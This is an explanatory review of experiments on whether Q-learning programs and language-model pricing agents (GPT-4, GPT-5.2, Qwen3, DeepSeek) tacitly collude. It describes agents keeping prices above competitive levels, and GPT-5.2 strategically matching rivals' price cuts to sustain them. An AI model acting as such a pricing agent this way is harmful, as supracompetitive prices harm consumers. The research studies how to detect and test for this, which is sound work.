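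Tran and Yu found a clear case of restraint without punishment among Q-learners that traded an asset instead of setting prices. Two traders privately know what the asset is worth. The more they order, the more the price moves against them, so together they earn the most if both hold back. The Q-learners went 86 percent of the way from the Nash outcome to the restraint of a cartel. But when one was forced to trade more, the other didn't respond, and the extra trading raised its profit. Q-learners that maximized only current profit, and so couldn't be deterred by future punishment, held back even more.

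The programs avoided large orders because random orders from other traders sometimes made such orders look unprofitable, and a program that stopped placing them never corrected its estimate. The programs stopped avoiding large orders when the researchers let them also update their estimates for orders they had not placed.

In the pricing market, the rival does respond to a price cut, but Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin pointed out in 2024 that Q-learners also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Tran and Yu confirmed this, finding that after one program raised its price by 10 percent, the other cut its price by 1.26 times the size of the rise. A firm trying to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to punish a price rise that sends it customers, so the programs may just be reacting badly to an unfamiliar situation. But the trigger strategies of repeated-game theory also respond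 to any unexpected price, including a higher one. And Q-learners designed to maximize only current profit showed no clear response to either a cut or a rise, which suggests that the price war is related to future profits.

A price cut would therefore probably lose money against these programs. It is less clear that this is why their prices rose.

### Language models that write about price wars

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer were the first to test whether such models would collude, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4. Garra describes their experiment and repeats part of it with another model in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

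In each period, a model received its cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market data and its own notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The two models in a market couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, both of which told the models to seek the highest long-run profit. In one version, they also warned against actions that would undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged exploration and noted that a price below the competitor's sells more units.

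Each version ran 21 times, for 300 periods each time. Prices ended above the Nash level with both, but they were much higher with the warning, in some runs above the joint-profit price. The notes from the models with the warning included the fact that a lower price sells more, so the higher prices were not due to the models lacking that information.

The model's notes also mentioned the danger of a price war, more often in the runs with the warning. To test whether these mentions affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced the notes with text about avoiding a price war, and had the model set a price again. It charged significantly more, which is good evidence that an expected price war can raise a language model's price.

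It does not show that the other model would have started one. As evidence that it would, Fish and colleagues relied on the prices in the ordinary runs, where each model's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. But a firm that only maximises current profit also charges less when its rival does. According to Tran and Yu, GPT-4 followed about 10 percent of a rival's price change with the warning and 2 percent without it. Under the same procedure, gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, followed 21 percent when they told it that only the current period counted. A model with no reason to punish a price cut can therefore appear to punish its rival more strongly than GPT-4 did.

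Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the two wordings, but lower prices. With the warning, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 percent above the joint-profit price. Without the warning, the average price was below the Nash price.

### Two copies of a market that differ in one price cut

Tran and Yu designed a more direct test. Suppose both firms charge 1.81. They copy the whole market, including both models' price histories and notes, force one firm in the copy to charge 1.63 for one period, and then let both versions continue. Both use the same random numbers, even for the models' choice of words, so any difference between them comes from the cut. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

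The random numbers reproduce answers more reliably for some models than for others. When Tran and Yu copied a market without forcing a price cut, models they ran on their own computers gave the same answer in both versions 94 to 98 percent of the time. Models they reached through OpenAI's service did so only 23 to 45 percent of the time. This lower match rate makes the results for those models noisier but doesn't bias them.

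A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than the response of a firm maximising its current profit and the price cut is unprofitable. Matching the cut in full can meet this test. Tran and Yu also ran versions in which the models' objective covered only the current period, and versions with all costs and prices multiplied by ten. Multiplying by ten leaves every equilibrium in the same relative position, so a model whose relative price changes is following some rule about numbers instead of playing an equilibrium.

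The table gives results for the main kinds of agent, each paired with a copy of itself. The forced cut was either a 10 percent reduction or a drop to the most profitable one-period price.

| Agent | Average price | Rival's response | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 1.80 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, with instructions to punish | 1.93 | 1.72 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.31 | 0.09 | Yes |
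| gpt-oss-20b | 1.53 | 0.23 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.03 | 1.01 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a matching rival | 2.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheating rival | 2.00 | 1.00 | No, in four of nine runs |

The second row shows that the test detects punishment when it occurs. A 10 percent cut near the Nash price loses money even if nobody responds, so the "no" for gpt-oss-20b is not evidence of punishment.

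### Models that only received instructions

Tran and Yu tested nine language models that had instructions but no training in the market, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Several of the others charged high prices, but mostly because they followed rules that had little to do with the rival. For six of the seven versions that Tran and Yu ran with their own instructions, multiplying all costs and prices by ten changed the relative price. Qwen3-32B followed cuts somewhat more than a firm maximising current profit would, but it did so even when its instructions made only current profit count.

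GPT-5.2 matched a 10 percent cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have followed 37 percent of it. Its notes contained the rule "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". To check whether this was just a habit, Tran and Yu took a session with high prices and kept the price history and the notes, including the plan to match, but changed the goal so that future profit no longer counted. GPT-5.2 then followed only 40 percent of the cut, about what current profit alone would justify. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model matches cuts strategically, to protect future profit, although it rests on four forced cuts in one session.

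GPT-5.2 was ready to match a price cut, but it seldom reached a profitable price. Only two of its eight sessions settled between the Nash price and the joint-profit price with profits near the cartel level. In another, both firms stayed at about 2.56, so far above the joint-profit price that they earned 39 percent less than they would have at the Nash price. Repeated-game theory also doesn't explain how firms find a profitable price, only how a threat can sustain a price.

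The other models' written responses did not reliably predict their behavior. Some mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. The notes in Fish and colleagues' experiment are therefore limited evidence of how models respond to a price cut, since a model may keep its price high to avoid a price war that its rival would never start.

### What training against different rivals teaches

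Tran and Yu also trained small language models in the market. The training has a model play many sessions and makes it more likely to choose prices that led to higher profits than usual. They worked mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, which without training charged so much that it earned 13 percent of the Nash profit. The behavior it learned depended on the rival it trained against.

Against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, which happens to be close to the Nash price. It ignored its rival and still added 0.50 when all costs and prices were ten times higher.

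The model learned to keep its price high against a rival that always charged the model's own previous price, because the rival matched every cut one period later. Tran and Yu then paired the trained model with a copy of itself, and both charged 2.00, twice their cost. When Tran and Yu forced one to cut its price, the other did not respond, and the cut earned an extra 39 percent of one period's Nash profit. The same happened in all three training runs. The model had never seen a rival cut first, so it had not learned how to respond.

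The last rival was a cheat that charged the joint-profit price in about half of the periods and cut it by 10 to 25 percent in the rest. The model could stop the cuts for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.10 less than both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price. A price war cost about a quarter of a period's Nash profit, but responding this way would have earned the model about 5 percent more over a session than matching the rival's price.

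The language model learned to respond to a price cut by copying the rival's last price, not by starting a price war. In each of the nine runs, it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Copying is easier to find because the rival's price is already in the prompt. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and rewarded the model as if it had chosen it, the model did learn to start price wars, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where they had forced it. Q-learners learned to start price wars without this intervention in 49 of 50 runs, with about thirty times as much experience.

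### Why matching deters only large cuts

When two copies of the model that trained against the cheat met, they usually charged 2.00 and matched each other's cuts. In four of the nine runs, this made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. In three it did not, and in the other two the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. Because nine runs is very few, Tran and Yu estimate only that the true share of runs in which the cut is unprofitable lies between 14 and 79 percent. These models had learned to earn as much as they could against a rival that cheats, and had not been trained to protect a high price.

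The demand formula shows why the protection is weak. Suppose both firms charge 2.00 and each copies the other's last price. If one firm has to charge 1.80 for a period, it returns to 2.00 in the next, while the other copies the 1.80. They then keep swapping the two prices. The firm that cut earns more than the 33.3 it would earn if both stayed at 2.00 when it is the cheaper firm, and less when it is the more expensive one.

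| Cut from 2.00 | Gain when cheaper | Loss when dearer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 percent | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 20 percent | 9.4 | 19.0 |

Since the gain comes first, a 5 percent cut is profitable however patient the firm is. A 10 percent cut loses money only if the discount factor is above 0.91, and a 20 percent cut loses money if it is above about 0.50. In Tran and Yu's tests, cuts of up to 5 percent are also profitable and cuts of 20 percent lose money. A 10 percent cut is close to breaking even, so it is profitable in some runs and not in others. Small cuts are profitable partly because 2.00 is above the price that maximizes joint profit, so both firms would gain if they lowered their prices slightly together.

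### The same profits from different strategies

The pair that trained against the matching rival and the pair that trained against the cheat both charged 2.00 in nearly every period and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, so their prices and profits don't distinguish them. The method that Fish and colleagues used can't distinguish them either, because it looks for a link between one firm's price and the other's previous price, and these prices almost never change. After a 10 percent price cut, however, one pair doesn't respond and the other matches the cut.

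When Tran and Yu put one model of each type in the same market, both again charged 2.00. The model that had trained against the matching rival lost money when it cut its price, because the other model followed, but a cut by the other model was profitable.

The difference affects how long the high price is likely to last. In the first pair, each model acts as if its rival would match any cut (v = 1). The rival in training did so, but the copy it now faces would not. The high price survives only because neither model tries a cut, and a manager who lowered the price for a day would find it profitable. Against the second pair, a manager who tried a large cut would find it unprofitable. Under the definition of tacit collusion used here, an expected response holds up the price in both pairs, but a cut would actually trigger that response only in the second.

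### When the sellers are not alike

In nearly all these experiments, each model faced a copy of itself or a rival the researchers had designed. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons at length before answering. They made some sellers patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. They also gave some sellers less access to competitors' past prices.

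| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
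| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Much of this fits the theory of punishment in repeated games. A short-sighted seller doesn't care about a later price war, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a cut. The drop from three sellers to five also fits, but the rise from two to three does not, since each additional seller should make undercutting more tempting. The difference in size between models had little effect on prices because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed.

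Keppo and colleagues did not force a price cut, so the high prices may not depend on punishment. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever the reasoning behind them, and that nobody can yet read a model's reasoning reliably. But Tran and Yu's test doesn't require reading it. The models came within 5 percent of the right price in simpler tests, both as a monopolist and in the one-shot game, so they were not just bad at setting prices. This gives the punishment explanation some support. Still, later punishment can't deter a short-sighted rival, and the price in that case remained 10 percent above the competitive level, so something else must account for at least part of the increase.

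### Telling a model not to collude

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, shows that high prices can be misleading. In its experiments, two copies of a small model built from DeepSeek-R1 started near the Nash price and played for 300 periods, with 20 runs for each set of instructions. The last column shows how far profits rose from the Nash level (0) towards the joint-profit level (1).

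| Instructions | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, with letters in place of words such as "price" | 2.83 | −1.31 |

When instructed to avoid collusion, the models charged more and earned less, so customers and firms were both worse off. This suggests confusion more than a hidden intent to collude. The last row is stronger evidence of confusion. When the instructions no longer said that the task was about prices, the models charged nearly twice the Nash price and lost most of their profit. Newer models seem to handle instructions against collusion better. The paper reports that such instructions steered GPT-5.4 away from collusion more effectively, and Keppo and colleagues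 found that GPT-5-mini also responded to them.

Programs that misjudge demand can earn profits above the Nash level without responding to each other at all, so the paper goes too far in treating such profits as possible only through collusion. Its figure of 0.44 is evidence that these models keep prices high with ordinary instructions, but it can't show whether they would punish a price cut. The tests with random demand can't show this either. Profits stayed about the same even when demand varied by up to 50 percent, but random demand makes collusion harder when it hides a rival's price cut, and here each model could see its rival's price.

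### From simulations to real markets

Critics of this research object that real markets have changing demand, different costs, new competitors and managers who can intervene. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets may make collusion easier, because the same firms often compete for years and demand follows predictable seasons. It also notes that outside a simulation nobody knows the true demand curve, so nobody can calculate exactly how far a price is above the competitive level.

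The reply is fair but incomplete, because the experiments themselves give the critics some support. Prices fell when sellers had different goals, data or software, as real competitors usually do. Prices also changed with the wording of the instructions and, for many models, with the currency unit. But competitors that rent the same software or use the same language model would be more alike than most firms, and some of the highest prices in the experiments occurred when sellers were alike.

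There is little field evidence. Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares. Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to provide data on a useful scale. The German petrol stations that adopted pricing software weren't using language models, and nobody made one of them cut its price while holding everything else the same.

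The models in these experiments are also not the newest. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Those may punish price cuts more often, since GPT-5.2 was the most capable of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing market. But greater ability doesn't always lead to punishment. In their trading market, the later GPT-5.5 played the Nash equilibrium and didn't respond when its rival deviated.

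A company could run Tran and Yu's test on its own pricing agent by copying the agent into a simulated version of its market. An outsider who can't copy the agent would have to compare markets where a seller cuts its price with similar markets where the seller doesn't, and would get a much less precise answer.
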